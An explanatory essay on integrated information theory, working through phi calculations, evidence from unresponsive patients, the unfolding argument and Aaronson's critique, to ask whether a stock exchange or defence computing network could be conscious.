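# Could a Stock Exchange or a Defence Computing Network Be Conscious? What Integrated Information Measures Imply

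## What does integrated information measure, and what is a non-behaving system?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, first proposed in 2004. Its main claim is that a conscious experience is identical to a certain kind of causal structure. A physical system has this kind of structure when its parts affect one another so thoroughly that dividing the system in any way loses something. Several measures, all called phi, quantify this loss. The definitions don't mention brains or nerve cells, so in principle IIT applies to any physical system, as the 2025 article *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* notes. This includes many things that people don't normally consider candidates for having a mind.

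A stock exchange is an example of a non-behaving system. Its computers take in orders, match buyers with sellers and publish prices. Traders and trading programs read the prices and send new orders, which move the prices again. A vast amount of information circulates this way, and most of it depends on the rest. Engel and Malone (2017), in *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction*, point out that the two ingredients of phi, specialised parts and dependence between them, are also the two things Adam Smith noticed about productive economies. People divide up the labour, and the "invisible hand" of the market combines their efforts. But an exchange does nothing that an onlooker would take as a sign of feeling, such as flinching or complaining. If consciousness goes with phi, and phi doesn't depend on such behaviour, then the lack of it is weaker evidence against consciousness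 than it seems.

"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023), the reference statement of the theory's current version, also uses it, and gives examples such as seeing a blue sky or dreaming of a friend's face. Intelligence and self-monitoring are not part of the definition. An exchange that detects a fault in its own software and halts trading is monitoring itself, but whether it is conscious remains an open question.

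A non-behaving system is one that lacks the kinds of behaviour from which people infer minds, such as speech, avoidance of harm or pursuit of goals. The label could mislead, because such a system may still produce plenty of output. A stock exchange publishes prices that lead to large gains and losses, and a defence computing network (the linked sensors, computers and communication lines through which an armed force tracks threats and directs its response) can trigger weapons. Both count as non-behaving because they lack humanlike behaviour. The boundary of the category is somewhat unclear, though, since a network that shoots down a missile heading for one of its own radars has done something that at least resembles avoiding harm.

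### How the theory reached version 4.0

*Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) traces IIT back to the "dynamic core hypothesis", which Tononi and the biologist Gerald Edelman published in 1998. They had noticed that every experience is both integrated (it comes as one whole) and differentiated (it is one of an enormous number of possible experiences), and they proposed that the brain activity behind it should have the same two properties. Their hypothesis was only about brains. The more ambitious attempt to say what would be enough for consciousness in general came in 2004, with the first version of IIT.

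The first version of phi measured a system's *capacity* to integrate information. *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* (Barrett and Seth, 2011) notes that this measure ignored time and changing dynamics, and that calculating it required perturbing arbitrary subsets of the system repeatedly and reversibly, which is possible only in simulations or trivial cases. In 2008, David Balduzzi and Tononi replaced it with a measure for systems that change state in discrete steps (IIT 2.0). *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) set out IIT 3.0, which derives its requirements from axioms about experience and identifies an experience with a maximally irreducible structure. IIT 4.0 followed in 2023, though its measure of whether a system forms a single whole appeared slightly earlier, in *System Integrated Information*,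 by William Marshall, Matteo Grasso and colleagues.

Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) changed the formula again in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, and the change matters for digital machines.

Every version still compares a whole system with the same system cut into parts. According to *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026), the versions vary in how they measure the difference and in which cut-up system they use for the comparison. These choices can change the answer a great deal, so saying that a system "has a phi of 3" means very little without naming the version.

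### From axioms about experience to postulates about matter

Tononi starts with experience, whereas most scientific theories of consciousness start with the brain and try to work towards experience. He asks what must be true of every experience, whatever its content, and then what a physical system would have to be like to match. Tononi and Boly (2025) call this a "consciousness-first approach" in the subtitle of *Integrated Information Theory*. The zeroth axiom of integrated information theory (IIT) is that experience exists, since anyone who doubts it is having an experience of doubting. Five further axioms follow, and each has a physical counterpart called a postulate.

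| Name | Axiom: every experience… | Postulate: a conscious system… |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | exists: there is something | has cause–effect power: its units can be affected and can have effects |
| Intrinsicality | exists for the one who has it | has that power over itself |
| Information | is specific, this one and no other | in its present state, picks out one particular cause state and one effect state |
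| Integration | is a whole that doesn't split into separate experiences | does so as a whole, and loses something under every division into parts |
| Exclusion | is definite, with this content and neither more nor less | consists of one definite set of units, at one definite grain |
| Composition | has structure, made of distinctions and relations between them | contains subsets with causes and effects of their own, which overlap |

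Albantakis and colleagues illustrate the axioms with someone who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body. The person experiences the scene as a whole, not as separate left and right halves (integration). The experience includes what is in front of them but not the wall behind their head (exclusion). Within the experience, the body is on the bed and the bed is in the room (composition).

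Albantakis and colleagues get from the axioms to the postulates by "inference to a good explanation", not deduction, so someone could accept every axiom and still reject the postulates. *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0's Realist Idealism* summarises their claim, which is still a strong one, as saying that each postulate is necessary, and all of them together are sufficient, for any physical system to be conscious. The argument for necessity is that nobody can conceive of an experience without the matching property. The argument for sufficiency is that any other property of experience is missing from some conceivable experience, so no further physical requirement should correspond to it.

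The argument for sufficiency is the weaker of the two. A physical condition could be necessary for experience without being a property of experience itself. Human consciousness fails within seconds when the brain's blood supply stops, but introspection could not have revealed this dependence. Whether an exchange or a defence network could be conscious depends heavily on the sufficiency claim, because such a system might satisfy the six postulates while differing from a brain in nearly every other physical respect.

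The exclusion axiom is also more open to dispute than the others. Barrett and colleagues, who are fairly sympathetic to IIT, say it is arguably the only one that is not obvious from introspection, though they consider it a reasonable assumption.

Albantakis and colleagues considered space, the flow of time, a sense of self, will and affect (the colouring of experience by mood), but left them off the list because experiences without them are conceivable and, they say, people have such experiences through dreams, meditation or drugs. So a system could meet every postulate without having a self, wishes or moods. Even if an exchange were conscious in IIT's sense, nothing might ever feel good or bad to it.

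### The steps of an IIT 4.0 analysis

To assess whether a small network is conscious according to IIT 4.0, an analyst first lists its units and the state each one is in, such as on or off. The analyst also needs the network's transition probabilities, which give the probability of each possible next state for every state the network could be in. Finding them requires setting the network to each state and seeing what happens, because passive observation can show two things varying together even when neither affects the other. Units outside the candidate system count as background, which may influence the system but adds nothing to its score.

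The choice of units raises the problem of grain, meaning the size of the units and the length of the time steps. In an exchange, the units might be transistors, servers or whole trading firms, and the time step might be a nanosecond or a minute. Barrett and colleagues list a third choice, which is what counts as a unit's state. For a nerve cell, the state might be whether it fired at all or how many times it fired. Different grains give different values of phi, and under IIT the correct grain is the one that gives the system the highest value. A large unit must also be more integrated internally than any system that could be made from its parts. Otherwise it counts as several units.

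Next comes the search for the system's cause and effect. For a present state *s* and a possible next state *e*, IIT 4.0 defines the intrinsic information as

p(e given s) × log₂ [ p(e given s) / p(e) ]

where p(e) is the probability of *e* averaged over all possible present states, with each counting equally. The logarithm measures how far the present state raises the chance of *e* above its ordinary level. The factor in front measures how concentrated the system's influence is on *e* in particular. Take a single unit that keeps its state from one step to the next with certainty. Chance would give 1/2, so the result is 1 × log₂ 2 = 1. If the unit keeps its state only three times in four, the result falls to 0.75 × log₂ 1.5, or about 0.44. The noise hurts twice, once in each factor. (The unit of measurement is the "ibit", a bit weighted by a probability, and ibits do not add up the way ordinary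 bits do.) The effect that the system "specifies" is the next state with the highest value. A matching calculation, run backwards in time, finds its cause.

The analyst next partitions the system by dividing it into parts, replacing the connections between them with random noise, and recalculating. If the chosen effect becomes much less probable, the connections mattered. A partition can remove each part's inputs, outputs or both. The analyst tries every possible partition to find the one that causes the smallest loss, after allowing for the number of connections each could affect. Without that allowance, the search would tend to pick a trivial partition that separates a single unit from the rest. The system's integrated information, or system phi (φs), is the loss at the weakest partition, on the cause side or the effect side, whichever is smaller. Albantakis and colleagues justify taking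 the minimum with the principle that "nothing exists more than the least it exists".

That gives a score for one candidate system, but any network contains many overlapping candidates. In a three-unit example from the same paper, the full trio has a system phi of 0.13 ibits, one pair within it has 0.17, and one of the single units has 0.04. Under IIT's exclusion postulate, only the candidate with the highest system phi among those that overlap is conscious. IIT calls that candidate a complex. Here the pair is the complex, so the trio is not conscious. After finding one complex, the analyst sets its units aside and searches the remainder, until the whole network is divided into complexes that don't overlap.

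A six-unit example shows how severe this rule can be. The six units together score 0.15, but four of them score 0.27, so the six-unit system is not a complex and therefore not conscious. Albantakis and colleagues concede that, seen from outside, it "undoubtedly behaves as a highly integrated whole". The rule gets more awkward when some of the parts are people, because a person and the larger system share units and so cannot both be conscious. The exclusion of overlapping systems rests on another stated principle, that "what exists is what exists the most", and not on the measurements alone. A theorist could keep all the same numbers and still allow overlapping systems to both be conscious.

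The last step applies only to complexes. The analyst checks whether each subset of the complex's units has a cause and an effect within the complex that don't reduce to those of the subset's parts. Each subset that passes contributes a "distinction". Distinctions are linked by a "relation" when their causes or effects overlap on the same units in the same states. The distinctions and relations together form the cause–effect structure. IIT identifies this structure with the experience and holds that its shape is how the experience feels. Structure phi (Φ) is the sum of the phi values of all the distinctions and relations.

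### Two quantities, and why one-way systems score zero

System phi determines whether a set of units is a complex, and therefore where one conscious system ends and another begins. Structure phi is meant to measure how much consciousness a complex has.

System phi and structure phi can differ widely. Albantakis and colleagues analysed a ring of six units in which each unit copies its neighbour with a little noise. The ring is a complex, with a system phi of 1.74 ibits, but its structure phi is just 7.65 ibits because only the individual units contribute distinctions. Lengthening the ring wouldn't raise its system phi. They then wired six units into a lattice, in which the units respond to different but overlapping sets of inputs. This change in wiring yields 27 of the 63 possible distinctions and more than 1.5 million relations, and raises structure phi to 11,452 ibits, about 1,500 times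 the ring's.

System phi and structure phi are easy to confuse. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains Φ as the self-influence a system loses under the best division into parts, and contrasts a system that has Φ with a heap of sand. This is a good, plain account of system phi, but the figure of 11,452 in the same passage is a structure phi, which can't be obtained directly by partitioning the whole system.

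A purely feed-forward system, in which influence runs only one way, has a system phi of zero, however large it is. In a chain of three units where A affects B and B affects C, one partition separates A from the other two by cutting the connections into A. There are none, so no probability changes and the loss is zero. The weakest partition sets the score, so the score is also zero. The same cut exists in any system where some part affects the rest but the rest does not affect it. A nonzero score therefore requires a recurrent system, in which every unit can influence every other, directly or through other units. A stock exchange meets this requirement if its traders are included, because prices go out to them and their orders come back. Meeting it does not guarantee a high score, since a loop that runs through a narrow bottleneck may leave very little integration across the weakest cut.

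The 2025 revision adds another condition for a system to have system phi above zero. Mayner and colleagues argue that a system can make a difference to itself only if it has alternatives, and that a system whose present state permits exactly one next state has none, at least from its own point of view. They therefore add a term for "differentiation", equal to −log₂ of the probability of the chosen effect (or cause), and cap system phi at that value. For a fully deterministic system, the probability is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so system phi is zero. The older part of the measure already gives a completely random system zero, so only systems between these two extremes can have system phi above zero.

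In the ring of six, each unit copies its neighbour correctly about 98.2 per cent of the time, so all six get it right together about 89.7 per cent of the time. Since −log₂ 0.897 is roughly 0.16, the ring's system phi drops from 1.74 ibits to 0.16, although the ring itself has not changed. Engineers work hard to make digital hardware deterministic, so anyone who wants to apply the newest formula to a computer has to look for the noise first. Mayner and colleagues suggest that it might come from fundamental physics, the grouping of small units into large ones, or fluctuations in the background.

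Nobody can calculate phi for an exchange or a brain, because the number of partitions, subsets and relations grows too quickly with the size of the system. Six units already allow up to 2⁶³ − 1 relations, about nine quintillion. Albantakis and colleagues accept that a full analysis is feasible only for idealised systems of a few units. Barrett and colleagues argue that phi isn't well defined for real physical systems at all. The formulas require the next state to depend only on the present state, which is false at many grains. If we describe an exchange by its latest prices, for example, its next prices will also depend on earlier orders still waiting in the queue. So any verdict about an exchange or a defence network has to be based on its architecture, using results like the one about feed-forward systems.

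### A version of phi that fits on the back of an envelope

There is a simpler formula that shows the basic idea with almost no machinery. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, call it whole-minus-sum integrated information. For a system that someone has divided into two parts,

phi = I(whole past; whole present) − [ I(part 1 past; part 1 present) + I(part 2 past; part 2 present) ]

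and the analyst uses the two-part division for which the result is lowest (again after a correction that stops lopsided divisions from winning automatically). I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. So the first term says how well the present state of the whole system reveals its past state, and the bracket says how much of that someone could get by examining each part on its own. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Information as a Common Signature of Dynamical and Information-Processing Complexity*, read it as a loss of predictive power: how much worse the system predicts its own future once someone treats it as two separate systems.

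Barrett and Seth introduced this observational version so that researchers could estimate phi from recordings of a system's activity, without perturbing it. It's one of many rival versions, which often give different results.

The smallest interesting case has two units, A and B, each of which is 0 or 1. There is only one way to divide this system in two. If all four joint states are equally likely, the whole system has 2 bits of uncertainty and each unit has 1 bit.

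Suppose first that each unit copies the *other*, so that the state (0, 1) becomes (1, 0). Knowing the present state of both units is enough to work out their past state exactly, so the whole-system term is 2 bits. But A's present state is a copy of B's past state, so it contains no information about A's own past, and the same holds for B. The parts contribute 0 bits, so phi is 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

If each unit instead copies *itself*, the pair's present state still reveals its past exactly, so the first term is still 2 bits. But each unit now also reveals its own past, which gives 1 bit per unit, so phi is 2 − 2 = 0. Treating the units separately loses no information, because neither affects the other. Engel and Malone give a larger example, a digital camera with a million light sensors. It can be in 2 to the power of 1,000,000 different states, but it integrates no information, because each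 sensor responds to its own patch of the scene regardless of the rest.

Two more cases show where the simple formula starts to mislead.

| Rule for the two units | Whole (bits) | Parts added together (bits) | Phi (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies the other | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Each copies itself | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B copies A; a fresh coin toss sets A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each copies itself, and the two always agree | 1 | 2 | −1 |

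In the last row only the states (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur, so the formula counts the same bit of history twice, once for each unit, and phi comes out negative. Mediano, Seth and Barrett suggest treating phi as a net balance, in which overlap between the information from the parts lowers the total. That's sensible for studying networks, but a net balance is much harder to interpret if phi is supposed to be an amount of consciousness.

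The third row is a feed-forward system, in which A influences B but B does not influence A. IIT 4.0 gives it a system phi of zero, but the simple formula gives it one bit. The formula is therefore a teaching example, not the IIT 4.0 calculation. It averages over all the states a system passes through, whereas IIT 4.0 scores one particular state. It leaves out the search for the right borders and grain, and it produces no structure. It also uses correlations, whereas IIT 4.0 requires causes. *Shannon information and integrated information* (Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, 2024) illustrates this last difference with two units that share an input. Each carries statistical information about the other, but neither affects the other.

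The pair that copy each other is the best case in the table, but its system phi is zero under the 2025 formula because the pair is perfectly deterministic.

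## Why does the theory say that consciousness needs no behaviour?

The formula for system phi does not include a system's effects on the world around it. The analyst treats everything outside the candidate system as background, so an output that leaves the system and never returns adds nothing to the score. If consciousness depends only on phi, a system could be conscious without any observable behaviour, and another system could do everything a conscious being does and experience nothing. Human cases give good evidence that consciousness can occur without behaviour, but the claim that behaviour as rich as ours could occur without consciousness depends far more on the theory itself.

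Dreaming is the most familiar human case of consciousness without behaviour. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2015) contrast a sleeper who lies still and silent while vividly aware of an imaginary scene with a sleepwalker who walks and talks but may experience nothing. The evidence for the dream comes later, when someone wakes the sleeper and asks. But hardly anyone thinks that waking creates the dream, so the experience must have occurred while the sleeper showed no sign of it.

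### Patients who cannot respond

Some people with severe brain injuries don't respond to anything a doctor asks of them, but their brain activity changes in the right way when someone gives them a mental task. Doctors call this cognitive motor dissociation. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), the largest recent study of the condition, pooled data on 353 adults from six centres. Trained staff examined each patient at the bedside using a standard scale. Within a week, researchers recorded the patient's brain activity while giving instructions such as "imagine playing tennis" or "open and close your hand". They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity at the scalp, or both.

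Of the 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) responded on fMRI or EEG. The true share could be higher, because the tests miss many people who can respond. Only 43 (38 per cent) of the 112 patients who responded to commands at the bedside also did so on fMRI or EEG. But the patients were not a random sample, the share of unresponsive patients who responded on the tests ranged from 2 to 45 per cent between centres, and the fMRI and EEG results agreed little more often than expected by chance.

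Just over half of the 60 patients had a diagnosis of "minimally conscious state minus", which means that they showed some behaviour that suggested awareness, such as following an object with their eyes, but did not obey commands. The published percentages imply that about 28 of the roughly 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state, or one in five, responded on the tests. *Can she hear me?* (2026) gives a figure of up to one in four for patients with a vegetative diagnosis, slightly more than these numbers support.

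Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, ran ten published EEG analyses on recordings from patients to whom nobody had given a command, so any positive result was false. Seven of the analyses gave positive results for between 0 and 6.9 per cent of the patients, but the other three did so for 14 to 23 per cent. One of those three compares the strength of brain rhythms at different frequencies, and some of the centres in the Bodien study used a comparison of that general kind, so a few of the 60 may be false positives. The problem looks fixable, because when Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected the way this analysis estimates uncertainty, it gave positive results for fewer than 1 per cent of new patients and still detected 93 per cent of sessions in which stroke patients were imagining a movement.

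Even a perfectly accurate test of this sort would detect something very like behaviour. To pass it, a patient has to understand an instruction, remember it and keep following it for minutes. Only the muscle movement is missing. These patients therefore show that consciousness can survive paralysis, but not that it can survive the loss of all the abilities that behaviour normally reveals. A test that doesn't require the patient to do anything comes closer to showing that.

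### An echo from the cortex

Casali and colleagues (2013) introduced such a test, the perturbational complexity index (PCI), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. A coil held near the head sends a magnetic pulse into the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and EEG electrodes record the electrical response over the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers average the responses to many pulses and work out which parts of the cortex responded, and when. They write the result as a grid of ones and zeros and compress it, as a computer would compress a file. PCI is the compressed size of the grid, adjusted for the proportion of ones.

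The index can be low for two reasons. If the pulse affects only the area under the coil, the grid is nearly empty. If the pulse spreads widely but every area responds alike, the grid is full but repetitive, so it compresses well. Casali and colleagues saw both patterns during deep sleep in one volunteer, whose PCI was 0.51 when awake. During sleep, the same pulse produced a brief local response, with a PCI of 0.21. A stronger pulse set off a wave across much of the cortex, but the index rose only to 0.23. A high score needs a response that is both widespread and varied, which reflects the integration and differentiation that Tononi started from.

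In 32 healthy people who were awake, PCI ranged from 0.44 to 0.67. In deep sleep or under any of three anaesthetics, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.31. Two patients with locked-in syndrome, who were aware but could communicate only by moving their eyes, scored between 0.51 and 0.62. One volunteer scored 0.46 during the stage of sleep when most vivid dreams occur, and reported a dream on waking.

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, then looked for a cut-off on the index, using 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. The conscious conditions included dreaming and anaesthesia with ketamine, a drug that can leave people unresponsive while they still have experiences. A cut-off of 0.31 separated conscious from unconscious conditions without error. The researchers chose it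 to fit these same 150 people, so the perfect score overstates its accuracy. But it did nearly as well on new patients. Of 38 in a minimally conscious state, 36 (94.7 per cent) scored above it.

Nine of 43 patients with a vegetative diagnosis also scored in the conscious range. In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) applied the same cut-off in Moscow and found a similar pattern. Eleven of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above it, as did 4 of 11 vegetative patients. Six months later, the researchers had follow-up information on three of those four. One had progressed to a minimally conscious state and two had not improved. The one recovery is weak evidence that the test had detected hidden consciousness. The lack of improvement in the other two is only weak evidence against it, because a person could stay conscious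 and never regain the ability to show it.

IIT inspired PCI, but PCI differs from phi. PCI measures how hard one particular response is to compress. Calculating it doesn't involve partitioning the brain, comparing the whole with its parts, or searching for the borders of a complex. Barrett and colleagues stress that researchers have computed only stand-ins for IIT's quantities on real brains, not approximations to them. They also say the PCI results fit weaker versions of IIT equally well, and arguably global neuronal workspace theory too, which holds that a person is conscious of something when the brain makes that information widely available to its other processes. The 94.7 per cent is therefore a success for PCI as a test on human brains, but it isn't evidence of how accurately phi would measure consciousness in anything else.

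### The same behaviour with zero phi

People also do complicated things without apparent awareness. A practised typist doesn't consciously choose each key. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells, yet people who lose most of it become unsteady and slur their speech without reporting any loss of consciousness. Tononi and Koch take such cases to show that neither clever behaviour nor a large number of nerve cells is enough for consciousness. IIT goes further and implies that a feed-forward system, in which influence runs only one way, could match all the behaviour of a conscious system and still have no experience.

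Two systems can behave identically but differ in phi, as a simple alarm can show. Suppose an exchange needs a warning light that comes on when a fault signal arrives and then stays on. An engineer could build it from two units, A and B, which are both off at first. At each step, each unit turns on if the other was on or if a signal has just arrived, so after a signal they keep each other on indefinitely. The light shows the state of A.

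The engineer could also build the alarm without a loop. Unit D1 copies the fault signal, and D2 copies D1 one step later, so together they store the last two signals. The light, O, comes on if a signal has just arrived or if D1 or D2 was on. The table shows what happens when a signal arrives only at step 1.

| Step | Fault signal | Looped alarm: A, B | One-way alarm: D1, D2 | One-way alarm: light O |
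|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on, on | on, off | on |
| 2 | off | on, on | off, on | on |
| 3 | off | on, on | off, off | on |
| 4 | off | on, on | off, off | off |

The two lights match for three steps, whatever the sequence of signals. At step 4 the one-way alarm no longer stores the fault. The engineer can put this off by adding more delay units, one for each extra step. To match the loop for a trading day of six and a half hours, at one step per millisecond, the one-way alarm would need about 23 million of them.

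While the looped alarm waits for a signal, A copies B and B copies A. Cutting either connection leaves one unit's next state to chance, so the pair has a system phi above zero in the 2023 version of IIT 4.0. (Under the 2025 formula, the pair would also need a little noise.) The one-way alarm has a system phi of zero, because nothing flows back to D1. So the pair would have some minimal experience and the one-way alarm would have none, although nobody watching the lights could tell the two alarms apart before step 4. Tononi and Koch do think that consciousness can occur in some very simple systems.

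The looped alarm has phi even when both of its units are off, because IIT counts what units would do in other circumstances as well as what they are doing now. Tononi and Koch predict that a cortex whose nerve cells are nearly all silent could still support an experience, and that the experience would disappear if a drug prevented those cells from firing. On this view, an exchange would not be unconscious merely because no orders were coming in.

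*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways to describe a system: by its inputs and outputs, by the algorithm that gets from one to the other, or by the physical structure that carries out the algorithm. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods, and two machines can run the same program on different hardware. Functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by what they do, whatever they are made of. Functionalists disagree about whether the inputs and outputs are enough or the algorithm matters too. IIT instead ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure, which can differ even between two machines running the same algorithm.

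### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, turn these equivalent systems against IIT. They call it "unfolding" when someone replaces a recurrent network with a feed-forward one that does the same job. Mathematicians have proved that networks of either kind can approximate any input–output function as closely as we like, given enough units. Supporters of IIT agree about this. Doerig and colleagues make this result the second of their four premises:

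1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements that trace back to people's reports of what they experience.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feed-forward system with the same inputs and outputs, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment can tell two such systems apart unless it measures their inner workings.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some pattern of inner workings indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they are trying to discover.

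Suppose an experiment on a person seems to support IIT. A feed-forward system with zero phi could take part in the same experiment and give the same reports. If supporters of IIT accept that this system is conscious, the theory is false. If they insist that it isn't, they can't cite the experiment as evidence, because the system's results are identical to the person's, and only someone who already believes IIT has a reason to agree with them. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is either false or outside science. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) notes that this would prevent the usual laboratory method of matching brain activity to reported experience from validating IIT.

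In one thought experiment, a surgeon replaces the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feed-forward implant that sends exactly the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient still enjoys the sound of the rain and says so. According to IIT, the patient's experience should have changed, but no report would reveal the change.

An engineer can also raise phi without changing a system's behaviour. The engineer can take a feed-forward network with zero phi, insert a component with enormous phi, such as a large grid of simple logic gates, and then add a second component that undoes whatever the first did to the signal. This can make phi as high as the engineer likes. With a suitable choice of component, a system could report seeing a picture of a cat while, according to IIT, it was smelling ham.

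Doerig and colleagues distinguish unfolded networks from philosophical zombies, the imaginary beings that act like people but have no experiences. Philosophers disagree about whether zombies are possible, but nobody disputes the mathematics of unfolding, and small examples are easy to build. Engineers have used both feed-forward and recurrent networks to play Atari video games at a superhuman level.

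### How much of the argument survives

The weakest premise is the fourth, that inner workings can't be evidence. Researchers had to begin with reports, but medicine has since moved beyond them. Doctors calibrated PCI on people who could report their experiences and then applied it to people who couldn't. Some of them now take a high PCI as a reason to doubt a vegetative diagnosis, giving inner workings more weight than outward behaviour. A defender of the premise could reply that this works only because the patients' brains resemble those of the calibration group. I think that reply is correct, and it limits how much the medical example can support IIT, but anyone who makes it accepts that inner workings can be evidence under some conditions.

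If the premises of Doerig and colleagues put IIT outside science, they also put most of its rivals there. Doerig and colleagues argue that functionalist theories escape, because a feed-forward network can still perform the functions that those theories require. In their example, a chain of layers copies information forward and makes it available to other processes at every step, which is all that global workspace theory requires. But someone could also replace the whole brain with a lookup table that pairs every possible history of inputs with the right output. The table would give the same reports without making information available to any other process, so global workspace theory would also have to treat two systems with identical reports differently.

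Some functionalists have reached the same conclusion. Kanai and Ma had earlier defined a system's functional states entirely by how it would respond to every possible series of inputs. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), they consider that definition incomplete, because it makes a recurrent system, its unfolded twin and a lookup table all equivalent. Their new definition also includes how each internal part would respond if someone interfered with another part. So a person can reject the idea that behaviour alone determines whether a system is conscious without accepting IIT.

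Supporters of IIT also reply that the theory doesn't need reports as its foundation because it starts from experience itself, and each of us knows directly that we are conscious. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that science needs measurements, and that nobody can measure first-person experience except through reports and brain activity. They also argue that IIT undermines itself. If a system's reports can stay the same while its experience changes or vanishes, then experience has no effect on reports, and we have no reason to trust the reports about experience on which IIT's axioms rest.

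The point about measurement is strong, but the charge of self-defeat goes too far. IIT identifies an experience with a causal structure, and in an ordinary brain that structure helps to produce the report. A different mechanism could produce the same words, but this doesn't show that experience played no part in the brain's report. The charge does hold for the system that smells ham and reports a cat, because the engineer has deliberately cancelled the effects of the high-phi component.

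In human brains, high phi probably goes together with efficient information processing. Doerig and colleagues suggest that this is because recurrent networks usually need far fewer nerve cells than feed-forward ones, and a brain has to fit inside a skull. They accept that measures related to phi may therefore be good markers of consciousness in people. But if the structure and the function always occur together in the people tested, reports alone can't show which of them matters. IIT's claims that the structure matters even without the function, and that the function isn't enough without the structure, therefore have to rest on its axioms and on the disputed step from those axioms to physical requirements.

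### From a silent patient to a silent exchange

The cases of unresponsive patients rebut the objection that an exchange can't be conscious because anything conscious would show it. They give much less support to the idea that an exchange *is* conscious. A patient who scores above the cut-off has a brain with the same kinds of cells and much the same anatomy as the brains of people who can speak, and was almost certainly conscious before the injury. The most natural explanation of a high score is therefore that ordinary human consciousness has survived without showing in the patient's behaviour. An exchange has no such history, and its servers have little in common with a cortex.

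Tononi and Koch accept that the usual signs of consciousness become less reliable as we move from healthy adults to infants, other animals and then machines. They think this is why we need a theory. But the unfolding argument also weakens the theory most where those signs are least reliable, because the theory's experimental support comes from the human end of that range. A researcher could send a large test order into a market and measure how well the resulting price movements compress, but without reports of waking or dreaming from the exchange, they would have no basis for setting a cut-off for consciousness.

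## Does a conscious grid of logic gates refute the theory?

One way to check what a theory implies about a system that can't report anything is to apply the theory to something much simpler and see whether the result is believable. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, applied this test to IIT in 2014, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. He described a machine that only multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed table, and calculated that its phi could far exceed a human brain's. Tononi replied that an even simpler device, a flat grid of identical logic gates, would be conscious if it were large enough.

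Aaronson asks which physical systems are conscious, which he calls the "Pretty-Hard Problem", and sets aside why consciousness exists at all. He thinks a theory should at least agree with common sense where common sense has a clear answer, such as that people are conscious and DVD players are not. He doesn't mind if a theory makes a thermostat very slightly conscious, but he objects if it makes simple machines *more* conscious than people.

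### A multiplication with no weak point

Aaronson used a version of phi close to Tononi's first one. The system is a list of n numbers, which all change at once by a fixed rule. An analyst splits the list into two parts, A and B, keeps B's numbers as they are, and sets A's at random. The effective information (EI) from A to B is how unpredictable B's next numbers become, in bits. The analyst repeats this in the other direction and adds the results:

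phi(A, B) = EI(A → B) + EI(B → A)

The analyst finds the weakest split by dividing each split's total by the size of its smaller part and picking the split with the lowest ratio. Phi is that split's original total.

Aaronson's rule treats the n numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with the polynomial's values at n different points. (Mathematicians call this multiplying by a Vandermonde matrix.) All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number p, so every result is a whole number from 0 to p − 1. With four numbers a, b, c and d, the new values are the remainders of:

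- a + b + c + d
- a + 2b + 4c + 8d
- a + 3b + 9c + 27d
- a + 4b + 16c + 64d

Suppose p is 101, A is the first two places in the list and B is the last two. If c and d stay fixed while a and b are random, the last two outputs are a + 3b and a + 4b, each plus a constant. Subtracting one output from the other gives b, and then a can be worked out. The two outputs are therefore as unpredictable as a and b. Together they carry 2 × log₂ 101, or about 13.3 bits, the most that two numbers of this size can carry. The other direction, from B to A, also gives 13.3 bits, for a total of 26.6.

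Every other split gives the same kind of result because, if p is large enough, any group of outputs carries as much information about any group of inputs as its size allows.

This caused Aaronson a technical problem, because all the splits tie for the lowest ratio and the measure doesn't specify which one to use. He solved it by keeping only half the rows of the table and using each twice. One even split then has the lowest ratio, and phi is (n/2) × log₂ p, half the information the system can hold. He calls this an "ironic little hack", since he had to make the system *less* integrated to give it a definite, large phi. He takes it as a sign that the measure isn't robust.

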